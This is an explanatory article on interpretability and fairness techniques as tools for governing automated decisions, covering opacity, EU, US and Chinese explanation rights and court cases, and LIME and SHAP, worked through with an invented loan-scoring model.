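# Interpretability and fairness algorithms as tools for governing AI decisions

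## What is the black box, and who wants to see inside it?

Interpretability methods are techniques for showing how an artificial intelligence (AI) system arrives at its outputs. Fairness algorithms are techniques for measuring and reducing differences in how such a system treats groups of people. Both come from computer science. Governments, standards bodies and researchers now propose them as regulatory tools because banks, employers and public agencies use automated systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment.

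The core of such a system is a *model*, the learned function that turns facts about a person into a score or an answer. Each input fact, such as income, is a *feature*. The system is a *black box* when the people who must judge it cannot see or follow how it gets from input to output. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt uses the term both for systems whose inner workings are unknown or inaccessible and for those whose workings are visible but too complex to follow.

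The meaning of "black box" has varied. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, credits the philosopher Paul Humphreys with identifying an early version of the problem about thirty years ago. Humphreys saw that the neural networks of the day raised a question physicists had already faced with Monte Carlo simulations, calculations built on large numbers of random draws. Some of those simulations were inscrutable in practice, but physicists used them anyway. Chinese legal scholars write of the "algorithmic black box" (算法黑箱), which Xu Feng (徐凤, 2019), in *人工智能算法黑箱的法律规制* ("Legal regulation of the AI algorithmic black box"), defines as the fact that AI algorithms are neither public nor transparent. This definition covers secrecy as well as the complexity that concerned Humphreys, and the two call for different remedies.

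### One refusal, from data to letter

A small invented loan model makes it easier to see where sight is lost. It takes three yes-or-no facts, each worth 1 for yes and 0 for no: steady income (I), low debt (D) and long residence (A). The formula is

score = 20 + 30·I + 20·D + 20·I·A

and an applicant needs 60 for approval. The last term is a product, so long residence adds its 20 points only for people who also have a steady income.

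| Steady income | Low debt | Long residence | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | either | 20 | refusal |
| no | yes | either | 40 | refusal |
| yes | no | no | 50 | refusal |
| yes | no | yes | 70 | approval |
| yes | yes | no | 70 | approval |
| yes | yes | yes | 90 | approval |

An applicant with low debt, no steady income and a short residence (I=0, D=1, A=0) scores 20 + 20 = 40, and the bank refuses the loan.

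The trouble starts before the model runs, when a person or another program turns bank statements into a yes or a no for "steady income". A freelance translator with regular clients but no employer might well be coded as a no. The applicant sees neither that coding nor the past cases from which the developers derived the weights. Those cases matter because, as Stoyanovich, Van Bavel and West point out in *The imperative of interpretable machines*, the same algorithm trained on two different datasets may make different predictions and different kinds of mistakes.

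The next step is the formula, which fits on one line here, but a commercial model may have hundreds of features and belong to a vendor that does not publish it. The formula's output, 40, carries less information than its inputs, since a long-settled applicant with the same debt and income would also score 40. Managers chose the threshold of 60, which is not part of the learned function. If they had chosen 40, this applicant would have a loan, so even a perfect account of the model would leave out one of the reasons for the refusal. The refusal letter may contain only a sentence or two.

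Several organisations may share these steps. A lender that buys its scores has to answer for a decision made partly on someone else's computer. Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so.

### Why people cannot see in

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell separated three causes of opacity, and much of the later writing follows her division. The first is secrecy, when a company or state agency does not disclose how its system works. The second is a lack of technical knowledge, since most people affected by code and statistics cannot read them. The third is complexity that even the builders cannot understand, because a learned model may combine its inputs in ways that do not match human reasoning.

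Chesterman, in *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, makes nearly the same distinctions and asks what the law can do in each case. A court can order a company to disclose a proprietary system. Judges who lack technical knowledge can call experts, as they do in other fields. Neither remedy helps when the experts don't understand the system either. Chesterman's example is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and whose programmers could not explain how it had found its strategies.

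Interpretability research deals mainly with this last kind of opacity. People often propose a technical fix when the problem is a refusal to disclose. The loan model above is simple, so if the applicant cannot find out why it produced a 40, the bank could fix that by publishing the formula. Tan and Fan (谭 and 范), in *算法"黑箱"的成因、风险及其治理* ("Causes, risks and governance of the algorithmic 'black box'"), also attribute opacity to weak law and companies' lack of any incentive to disclose, neither of which better mathematics would fix. Complexity is also less widespread than the debate can make it seem. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* notes that many decision systems rely on decision trees and other fairly readable models rather than on deep neural networks.

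Opacity is sometimes acceptable. Chesterman notes that regulators approve drugs on the strength of clinical trials even when nobody knows quite how the drugs work. But those trials justify a drug by its results across many patients, while a court owes each defendant a judgment on the individual case. Chesterman also worries that decisions nobody can scrutinise do not improve and can hide discrimination. Amazon shut down a résumé-screening program after its programmers found that it had learned from ten years of data to rate women's applications lower than men's.

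### What an explanation can be

Mittelstadt warns that researchers do not agree on vocabulary, so a few definitions will help. An *interpretable model* is simple enough for a person to read its rule directly. Mittelstadt reports one test, which a model passes if a well-informed person could consistently predict its outputs. The loan model passes because anyone with the table can make those predictions.

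A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after the model is built. Many such methods build a second, simpler model that imitates the black box, either for all inputs or only for those close to one case. Mittelstadt objects to calling this simpler model an explanation. It is a tool for deriving statements about the original, and those statements hold only where it imitates the original well.

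Explanations also differ in scope. A *global explanation* covers the whole model. For the loan model, it would be that approval requires a steady income plus either low debt or long residence. A *local explanation* covers one decision. Here, it would be that this applicant got the 20 points everyone gets and 20 more for low debt, but had no steady income, and nobody scores above 40 without one.

*Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Suppose the bank's letter gave short residence as the reason for the refusal. A loan officer would find that believable, and the applicant might too, but it is false of this model, because changing A from 0 to 1 and nothing else leaves the score at 40. An explanation can be plausible and entirely unfaithful, and a reader who sees only the letter cannot tell.

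A *fairness metric* is a number that compares a model's decisions or errors between groups. If the bank approved 60 of every 100 applicants born in the country and 45 of every 100 born abroad, the gap of 15 percentage points would be one such metric. There are many others, and they can conflict. The groups that matter most in law are *protected groups*, whose members share a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, on which the law forbids discrimination. The loan model has no feature for ethnicity, but among applicants with a steady income and high debt, it gives long-settled residents a score of 70 and newcomers 50. If newcomers mostly belong to one ethnic group, that group will get fewer loans. Lawyers use the term *disparate impact* when a rule produces unequal results for a protected group without mentioning that group.

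### The proposal

The main argument for governing AI with these techniques is that a rule against unfair or mistaken decisions does little good unless someone can detect a breach and trace it to a cause that an engineer can fix. With a complex model, people tend to learn of an error only after it has done harm, and then cannot tell which part of the system produced it. Explanation methods would let them trace the error to its source. Fairness algorithms would help them detect and correct discrimination, which a single decision rarely reveals. A woman whom a bank turns down for a loan, for example, cannot tell from her letter that men with the same record were approved. A metric can reveal the pattern, and an algorithm that adjusts the model until the metric improves gives the developer a way to comply. Legislators would set the aims, and the techniques would give inspectors a way to check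 whether they are met.

An Jincheng (安晋城, 2023) argues in *算法透明层次论* ("Levels of algorithmic transparency") that explainable AI supplies the technical basis for opening the black box. In An's view, transparency also has a value of its own beyond helping to find errors, because it checks algorithmic power and so protects people's freedom and dignity.

Official bodies in several countries have adopted some version of this argument. In China, the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), published by the standards committee TC260, puts explainability first among the risks of models and algorithms, with bias and discrimination second. According to the framework, a "black-box or grey-box inference process" leads to outputs that nobody can predict or trace, which makes it hard to correct faults quickly or to hold anyone accountable. It calls for constant improvement in explainability and for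 faithful explanations, "accurately reflecting the process by which AI systems produce outcomes". To counter bias, it calls on developers to filter training data, verify outputs and remove as many discriminatory tendencies as they can.

The idea had appeared in Chinese policy before. In December 2020 a research institute under the industry ministry, writing with Baidu, Tencent and other companies, described AI security technology in general as an "important support" (重要支撑) for carrying out ethical norms and legal requirements (Wei, Wei and colleagues [魏, 魏, 2020], *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）* ["AI security framework"]). A second version of the TC260 framework followed in September 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that it keeps explainability among the technical measures, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the framework's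 core as the pairing of specific risks with technical countermeasures. Neither version is binding law.

In 2020, Britain's data-protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, a national research centre, issued guidance that, as Mittelstadt describes it, distinguishes six things an explanation may cover: the rationale for a decision, who is responsible, what data went in, and what steps the organisation took over fairness, over safety and performance, and over social impact. Only the rationale clearly requires examining the model's logic, and most of the rest can be covered by keeping records. New York City convened the first US task force on automated decision systems in 2018. Its 2019 report recommended using such systems where they are beneficial, reduce potential harm and promote fairness, accountability and transparency. Stoyanovich and colleagues doubted that these principles could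 become policy while the public distrusted the city's handling of AI, and argued that overcoming that distrust required interpretability.

These are all aims. The TC260 drafters ask for accurate explanations but don't say how to test accuracy. They also call for more research on explainability, which suggests they knew the tools were unfinished. In January 2022, the Carnegie Endowment (2022) thought that Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms might push companies towards interpretability methods, and described the field as "emerging but very immature".

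### Four readers

Much interpretability research has served the people who build models. Stoyanovich and colleagues note that researchers know less about what everyone else needs, and those needs differ a good deal.

The person affected wants to know why they got this decision and whether it was right. For the applicant with 40 points, a useful answer includes the fact that decided the case and the value the bank had on file for it. An applicant who learns that the file lists "no steady income" can produce two years of invoices. This is *contestability*, the ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed. However, Stoyanovich and colleagues cite research showing that people accept outcomes that do not benefit them as long as they see the process as fair, so an explanation can also calm an applicant who ought to appeal.

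Loan officers, doctors and judges who work with the system have a different question, which is whether to trust a particular output. They take responsibility for the result, and it helps them to know when the model is likely to be wrong. A correct account of the formula would not warn a loan officer that the income feature handles freelancers badly.

An auditor or regulator must find out whether the system is lawful, and one applicant's story is a small part of the evidence. They need results for thousands of people, broken down by group, and the records that let them reconstruct individual cases. Mittelstadt calls this traceability, and it comes first because nobody can compute an explanation from data that the organisation did not keep.

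The public asks whether anyone should use the system at all. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, the information scientist Ben Green judges an algorithm less by accuracy scores or fairness metrics than by its effects in use. The loan model's formula shows that the bank refuses everybody without a steady income, however good the rest of their record. The public might ask whether a bank should do this, which is a question about lending rather than about the formula. Chesterman allows that for some decisions the right answer may be to keep machines out.

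These interests also conflict. A bank that publishes its exact rule helps applicants and auditors, but also competitors and anyone who wants to game the score.

### Kroll's objection

The computer scientist Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, thinks the whole debate looks in the wrong place. To call a computer system a black box is, for Kroll, a category error. People build each system for a purpose and at some point judge it fit for that purpose, so they must have had reasons, and outsiders can demand to see them. Where a system stays opaque, the cause is the power of those who control it over those it affects. If its builders simply ran a learning algorithm over some data without asking what the result should capture, the right word is malpractice. (The philosopher Xu Meng (徐勐), in *在伦理之前* ("Before ethics"), takes nearly the opposite view and treats the black box as an inborn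 technical defect of machine learning, to be handled as a technical problem before anyone passes moral judgment.)

Kroll proposes two ways of understanding a system without explaining each output. One is to examine its design, including what the requirements were, who set them, which alternatives the designers rejected and why, and which tests show that the finished product meets the requirements. The other is to examine its behaviour by measuring inputs, outputs and consequences. If a credit model had learned that well-dressed people repay their loans, a competent review would reject it because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, however the model calculates its scores. Aviation systems are also very complex, yet they come with strong guarantees of safety.

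On this view, explanations can do harm, because a system produces them for wrong answers as readily as for right ones, and people tend to believe a machine's output. A right to an explanation of an individual decision also doesn't expose discrimination, which appears only across many decisions.

Some Chinese scholars also favor governing algorithms without opening the black box. Zhang, Yan and Zhang (张, 闫 and 张, 2024), in *如何实现"黑箱"下的算法治理？* ("How to govern algorithms under the 'black box'?"), recorded what platforms recommended to users and found that they could measure differences between the recommendation algorithms' results from outside. They propose that regulators run such tests on a large scale and leave the box shut. Shen Weiwei (沈伟伟), in *算法透明原则的迷思* ("The myth of the algorithmic transparency principle"), argues that transparency is usually neither feasible nor necessary, and prefers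 to hold people accountable after the fact.

This is persuasive as an account of what regulators should ask for first. Most of what an auditor needs, and nearly all of what the public needs, is in a system's purposes, records and results. But Kroll concedes that design information "generally is not available to the people who need it for review", and that badly documented development is remarkably common. Reviewers can then fall back on testing the system from outside, but the loan model shows the limits of this. It has four pairs of applicants who differ only in length of residence, and in three of the pairs both applicants get the same decision. A tester who skipped the fourth pair, with a steady income and high debt, would conclude that residence plays no part. Anyone can try all eight combinations of three features, but thirty features have more than a billion combinations, and a tester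 would need some knowledge of the inner logic to know where to look. A controller may also cheat. Chesterman recalls that Volkswagen wrote code that gamed the regulators' emissions tests.

Kroll's approach serves the applicant worst. Design records might prove that the bank checked its rule against thousands of past borrowers and that the rule predicts default well, but they would not show that a 0 in the income field caused this refusal. Kroll does count existing rights to see and correct one's data as part of the remedy, and those rights would let the applicant find the 0. But the applicant still would not learn that the 0 mattered, or that correcting it would raise the score from 40 to 70 while correcting the residence field would change nothing.

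## What does the law require to be explained?

People in the European Union who are turned down by an automated system can demand an explanation under three statutes. Which one applies depends on what the decision is about and how much of it was automated.

The oldest of these laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), places its duties on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A controller may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) adds that anyone subject to such a decision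 can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the decision's significance and likely consequences. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, part of a preamble that has no binding force of its own, and lawyers argued for years over whether the regulation contained a right to an explanation.

The second statute, the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, covers loans. Article 18(8) entitles a consumer to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the lender's assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. The consumer can also ask for human intervention and a review. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, points out that this right has a much lower threshold than the GDPR's, because automated processing only has to be "involved". A bank must still explain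 its assessment if a program helped with it, even when loan officers sign every refusal.

The third is the AI Act of 2024, which separates *providers*, who develop AI systems, from *deployers*, the organisations that use them to make or support decisions. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to equip the deployer to interpret its output. This gives the applicant nothing directly, but a bank can hardly explain a bought-in score that it doesn't understand. Under Article 86, the affected person can require the deployer to explain, in a "clear and meaningful" way, what part the AI system played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were.

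| Duty | Who owes it to whom | Which decisions | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controller to the person affected | Solely automated, with legal or similarly serious effects | 25 May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Lender to consumer | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | Any use of a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, such as those for hiring and credit |
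| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to the person affected | Decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, with legal or similarly serious effects | 2 August 2026 on the face of the text |

### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

The word "solely" in Article 22 once created a loophole. A credit agency could say that it only calculated a score and that the bank made the decision, while the bank could say that its decision involved more than a machine. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely closed this loophole on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency (C-634/21).

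A bank refused a loan to a person known in the case as OQ after receiving a SCHUFA score. OQ asked the agency what data it held and demanded that it erase entries OQ thought were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but would not reveal which facts it used or how it weighted them, which it regarded as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions. The data-protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against the agency. OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22.

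The judges held that producing a credit score is itself a decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost every case. The judges were concerned that if only the bank made a decision, the applicant could ask only the bank about the logic behind the score, which the bank generally did not know. The agency knew the logic but would have no duty to explain it to the applicant.

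"Draws strongly" is a matter of degree. In the invented loan model from the previous section, a score below 60 always means a refusal, so whoever calculates the score makes the decision. A bank whose officers regularly overrule the score would probably fall outside Article 22, but the judges did not say how often the officers would have to do so.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the explanation must contain

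*SCHUFA* settled who can owe an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile operator had refused customer CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found CK's finances insufficient.

CK complained to the Austrian data-protection authority, which ordered the agency to disclose meaningful information about the logic behind the score. The agency sued, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from adding to what it had already told CK. It lost in October 2019, when Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that it had breached Article 15(1)(h). The agency had sent CK a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but nobody could tell from this how the score came about. The judgment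 became final, but when CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, the city refused. The city said the agency had done enough, although the agency had provided nothing further since the judgment, so CK went to court again.

The Vienna administrative court now had to determine exactly what the agency must disclose, and it appointed an expert to draw up a list. The expert said the agency should disclose at least the personal data that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value CK received on each factor, and the intervals within which different inputs earn the same value. The agency should also supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check its answer. CK had good reason to want a check, because the information CK received suggested a very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had marked CK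 as unable to pay €10 a month.

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, read with recital 71, gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated mechanism works and the result it produced for them. This largely settled the old dispute over whether such a right exists. The judges began their analysis with the word "meaningful", which varies between the language versions. The Dutch text uses a word for useful, the Romanian text uses one for relevant, and the German term can mean either intelligible or having a certain value. The judges treated these senses as complementary.

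The controller has to set out the procedure and the principles it "actually applied", clearly enough for the person to tell which of their data the system used. The complexity of a system does not excuse the controller from explaining it. Sending a complex formula, such as an algorithm, would not satisfy the duty, and neither would a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The judges derived this from the purpose of the right, which is to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it. People cannot do this if they cannot follow the explanation.

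For credit profiles, the judges suggested that a national court could accept, as sufficiently transparent, a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a *counterfactual explanation*. The applicant in the loan example would learn that a steady income on file would have brought approval. Whether that is enough to support a challenge is a separate question. The suggestion also moved the law towards explaining individual cases. Górski reports that the Amsterdam court of appeal and the Austrian Federal Administrative Court had each accepted the weights a system uses across all cases as sufficient. Those weights do not show which fact mattered for one applicant.

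The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would expose a business secret. Instead, a controller that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. The weighing should not end in a refusal to provide any information.

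The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be true of the system, and the judges held that if the real profiling differed from the version CK had received, the agency must explain the difference. The Vienna court had also asked whether people must receive enough information to verify the explanation themselves, but the judges did not grant that. They pointed to the ordinary right of access for checking one's own data, and they relied on official guidelines under which a controller need not disclose the full algorithm. Applicants can therefore find out that their file lists "no steady income", but must rely on the company's account of how the model used it. The commentary *Dun & Bradstreet*, published by the Institute for Information Law in Amsterdam, calls the ruling a pyrrhic victory for people who want to contest AI decisions. It objects that the judges excluded in-depth technical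 information and added a burdensome balancing procedure.

### Has Article 86 started to apply?

Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the Official Journal published the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postpones much of it. The rules for the high-risk systems in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The right to an explanation was not necessarily postponed with those rules.

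The amended Article 113 postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 13. On its wording, Article 86 still applies from the general date of 2 August 2026, which covers every provision without an exception of its own. Article 86 belongs to Chapter IX, as the *Article 86* page of the Commission's AI Act Service Desk shows. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the same three sections as postponed. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes 2 August as the start date for whatever legislators had not postponed.

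The first, less serious complication is that Article 86 covers decisions based on a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", but Article 6(2), which classifies those systems as high-risk, is postponed until December 2027. A deployer could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until then. A claimant could answer that Annex III is enough to identify the systems, and that legislators could have added Article 86 to the list of postponed provisions if they had wanted to delay it. The claimant's argument seems stronger.

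The second complication is Article 111(2), which covers older systems. If a high-risk system was on the market before the start date of Chapter III, the act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly after that date. "Operators" includes deployers, and every hiring tool in use today is already on the market. On a literal reading, an employer who uses one owes no explanation under Article 86 until someone significantly redesigns the tool, and not before December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without a redesign. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, because the recital that explains it discusses providers, new units of an existing product and certification, but not explanations to individuals. For now, a rejected job applicant can cite Article 86 but would be unwise to rely on it alone.

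Even at its strongest, the article applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right, as its third paragraph states. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, which the Consumer Credit Directive covers, and the GDPR covers fully automated decisions in other fields. That leaves mainly decisions in which a person plays a real part, such as a recruiter choosing from a list that software has ranked. The employer would have to explain what the software contributed and what the main elements of the rejection were. It could do that fairly well without knowing how the ranking model works, for example, by saying that the software put the application in the bottom half and the recruiter read only the top half.

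### United States: the reasons for a refusal

American lenders have had to explain credit refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, an applicant who is refused credit is entitled to the specific principal reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on the regulation requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which is a plainer demand for faithfulness than the European statutes contain.

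Under the same commentary, a lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In its example, a letter may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

Under the commentary, a lender can also choose the reasons from a scoring system in more than one way. One way is to average the points on each factor among applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, then name the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below those averages. In the loan model, the passing applicants closest to the threshold of 60 have 70 points. They all have a steady income, along with either long residence or low debt. Suppose these two groups are the same size.

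| Part of the score | Refused applicant | Average of those with 70 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Low debt | 20 | 10 | none |
| Income and residence together | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The method correctly lists income as the first reason. But the model also awards 20 points for income and residence in combination, and the method does not specify which factor those points belong to. A lender that assigns them to residence would give "length of residence" as its second reason. That reason has some basis, because the model does score residence, but a longer residence would not have changed this applicant's score. The method suits scorecards in which each factor earns separate points, and it works less well when the model includes even one product term.

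The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, stated in a 2022 circular that lenders who use complex algorithms must give specific reasons, as other lenders do, and that not understanding their own model is no excuse. In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders against choosing the closest reason on its sample form when that isn't the real one. The circulars are guidance, but the duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so lenders would still have to give accurate reasons if the bureau withdrew both circulars.

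States have also begun to regulate automated decisions beyond credit. California's privacy agency has issued rules for businesses that use automated technology to replace or substantially replace human judgment in significant decisions such as hiring, housing and lending. Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. When a consumer asks, the business must explain the technology's logic so that the consumer can understand how it processed their information to produce an output, and must say how it used that output. These duties roughly combine the GDPR's requirement to explain the "logic" of an automated decision with the AI Act's requirement to explain the AI system's "role" in a decision. However, the underlying California statute exempts personal data covered by federal financial-privacy law, so much ordinary bank lending falls outside the rules. Colorado's first AI act, from 2024, required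 deployers to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision, how far the AI system contributed, and what kind of data it used. Legislators postponed the act before it took effect, and a newer Colorado statute, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### China, and the view from bank supervision

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, contains a right much like the European one. When an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, Article 24 lets that person demand an explanation from the organisation and refuse a decision made solely by automated means. The article does not specify what the explanation must cover. It also requires decisions to be fair and bars companies from using automated decision-making to impose unreasonable differences in price, whereas the GDPR's explanation provisions do not regulate outcomes.

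The rules on recommendation algorithms that followed in March 2022 require a platform to tell users that it is using such an algorithm and to publish the algorithm's basic principles, purpose and main operating mechanisms. Services that can sway public opinion must also file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Much of this is global explanation, which would not tell users why the platform treated them in a particular way. Another provision requires platforms to give an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on a user's rights.

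Bank supervisors are concerned with whether a bank understands the models it depends on. In *Managing explanations*, a 2025 paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that existing guidelines on model risk seldom mention explainability explicitly. The guidelines imply it, because a bank cannot document, validate and oversee a model that its staff cannot explain. Applied strictly, they could keep banks from using complex models that perform better. The paper suggests that supervisors might accept less explainable models in return for better performance, if the bank manages the risk through closer monitoring, better data governance and human oversight. For models that set a bank's capital requirements, supervisors could limit where the bank may use them or set a minimum for the requirements they produce. An applicant's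 right to reasons leaves less room for this trade-off, because a minimum capital requirement does not tell applicants why the bank refused them.

### Must the explanation match the model?

A bank could meet several of these duties with different letters about the same refusal. In the United States, "no steady income" would be an adequate reason. The GDPR requires the bank to explain what data the system used and what principles it applied to them, and Article 86 of the AI Act requires an explanation of the system's role in the decision. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, examined several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability, and concluded that each requires explanation methods with different properties. They found that existing methods did not fully meet the requirements in any of these areas, and that correctness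 was among the main shortcomings.

The European provisions do not mention faithfulness, so the requirement has to come from interpretation, as it did with "actually applied". Nor does the text of the AI Act give engineers a level of accuracy to aim for. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026; XAI means explainable AI) shows how much interpretation the act needs. A legal expert on the team first grouped the act's provisions into explanation requirements. The team then translated these into constraints on faithfulness, robustness and complexity, and marked each as mandatory, desirable or unspecified.

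In 2026, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber reviewed the academic literature that tries to connect law with explainable AI. They found that most of it fails to do so, according to *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026).

Górski thinks that better technical explanations would not solve the problem. When companies give consumers the output of explanation software, the result is what Górski calls a "regulatory fiction", formal compliance with no real effect. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the *context of discovery*, how someone in fact reached a conclusion, and the *context of justification*, the reasons that support it. People expect a judge to set out the facts and the law and argue from them to the result, not to report which neurons fired during deliberation. A judge who relies on an expert witness cannot just write that an expert has settled the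 matter, and Górski holds that a bank relying on a credit agency should meet the same standard. It should give the consumer the facts of the case, the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and an argument from these to the refusal. In support, Górski cites European data-protection guidelines under which a company should say which categories of data it uses and why they are relevant, how it builds a profile, and how it uses the profile in the decision, none of which involves numerical weights.

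Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from much the same law, arguing that explainable AI is essential to meeting the transparency duties that accompany Article 22. Górski accepts that technical methods help developers look for bugs and biases, so the disagreement is narrower than it sounds and concerns what explanation consumers should receive.

Górski's case is strongest on who can use these explanations. In studies Górski worked on, lawyers who saw text with the influential fragments highlighted were unsure how to interpret the highlights, and tax lawyers found the output unlike anything they normally work with. Borrowers who have been refused loans would probably not do much better. Górski also cites research that found banks value interpretability mainly for improving their models and less as a service to customers.

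The proposal works less well for lenders than for judges, because a lender's decision doesn't depend on the reasons given for it. A judge's stated reasons may differ from the private causes of the decision, but this is tolerable because the judgment depends on the stated reasons, and an appeal court can overturn it if they are bad. A lender is generally free to refuse, and its refusal stands even if its justification is bad. In its letter about short residence, the bank could cite its duty to lend responsibly and argue from that duty to the refusal, and the letter would still be false about the model. Similarly, Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting was easy to read but didn't account for the result. A consumer needs a justification in Górski's sense, but someone with access to the model has to confirm that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the score.

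## How do feature scores explain a decision, and can they be trusted?

A lender whose model is too complex to read can get its stated reasons from a second program that examines the model. Most popular programs of this kind produce a *feature attribution*, a post-hoc explanation that gives each feature a number for its share in the output. In the invented loan model, the refused applicant's explanation would have one number each for income, debt and residence. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods for calculating these numbers.

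### LIME: a simple model of the neighbourhood

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It rests on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may behave simply close to one case. The program never looks inside the model. It only sends inputs and reads outputs, in four steps:

1. It makes many altered copies of the applicant's file by changing features at random.
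2. It runs each copy through the model and records the score.
3. It gives each copy a weight, exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the copy's distance from the real file and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. It fits a linear model to the weighted copies, usually with a cap on the number of features. The coefficients are the explanation.

The fit minimises the weighted sum of squared differences between the black box's scores and the linear model's.

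The refused applicant has low debt, no steady income and a short residence (I=0, D=1, A=0), and a score of 40. Suppose σ is so small that only copies with a single change count. A steady income raises the score to 70, removing the low debt lowers it to 20, and a long residence leaves it at 40. The coefficients are therefore 30 for income, 20 for low debt and 0 for residence, which correctly describes what each change would do alone. Now suppose σ is so large that all eight possible applicants count equally. The best linear fit has coefficients of 40, 20 and 10, so residence appears to matter. The fitted model also gives the applicant a score of 35 instead of 40. Nothing in the loan model, which is the same in both cases, determines the right σ.

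Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case being explained. They suggested measuring how well the linear explanation fits the model there and showing the user the result.

### SHAP: dividing up a gap

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). It borrows a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players, and the winnings are the gap between the applicant's score and some reference score. The share of feature i is

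φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and S is a group of features that does not include i. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of features in the group. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and all others have the reference's values. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i switches from the reference's value to the applicant's. The first bracket is the group's weight, where "!" means factorial (3! = 3·2·1). If the features switch one at a time in random order, this weight is the probability that the features in S, and no others, switch before i.

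The reference is an applicant with a steady income, low debt and long residence, who scores 90. The gap to explain is 40 − 90 = −50. Both applicants have low debt, so only income and residence need switching, and either can be switched first.

| Order of change | Effect of income | Effect of residence | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then residence | −50 (90 to 40) | 0 (40 to 40) | 0 |
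| Residence, then income | −30 (70 to 40) | −20 (90 to 70) | 0 |
| Average, the SHAP value | −40 | −10 | 0 |

The order matters because the model awards 20 points for the combination of income and residence. Switching either one removes those points, so the feature switched first is assigned the whole loss. Averaging over the possible orders splits the loss evenly between the two.

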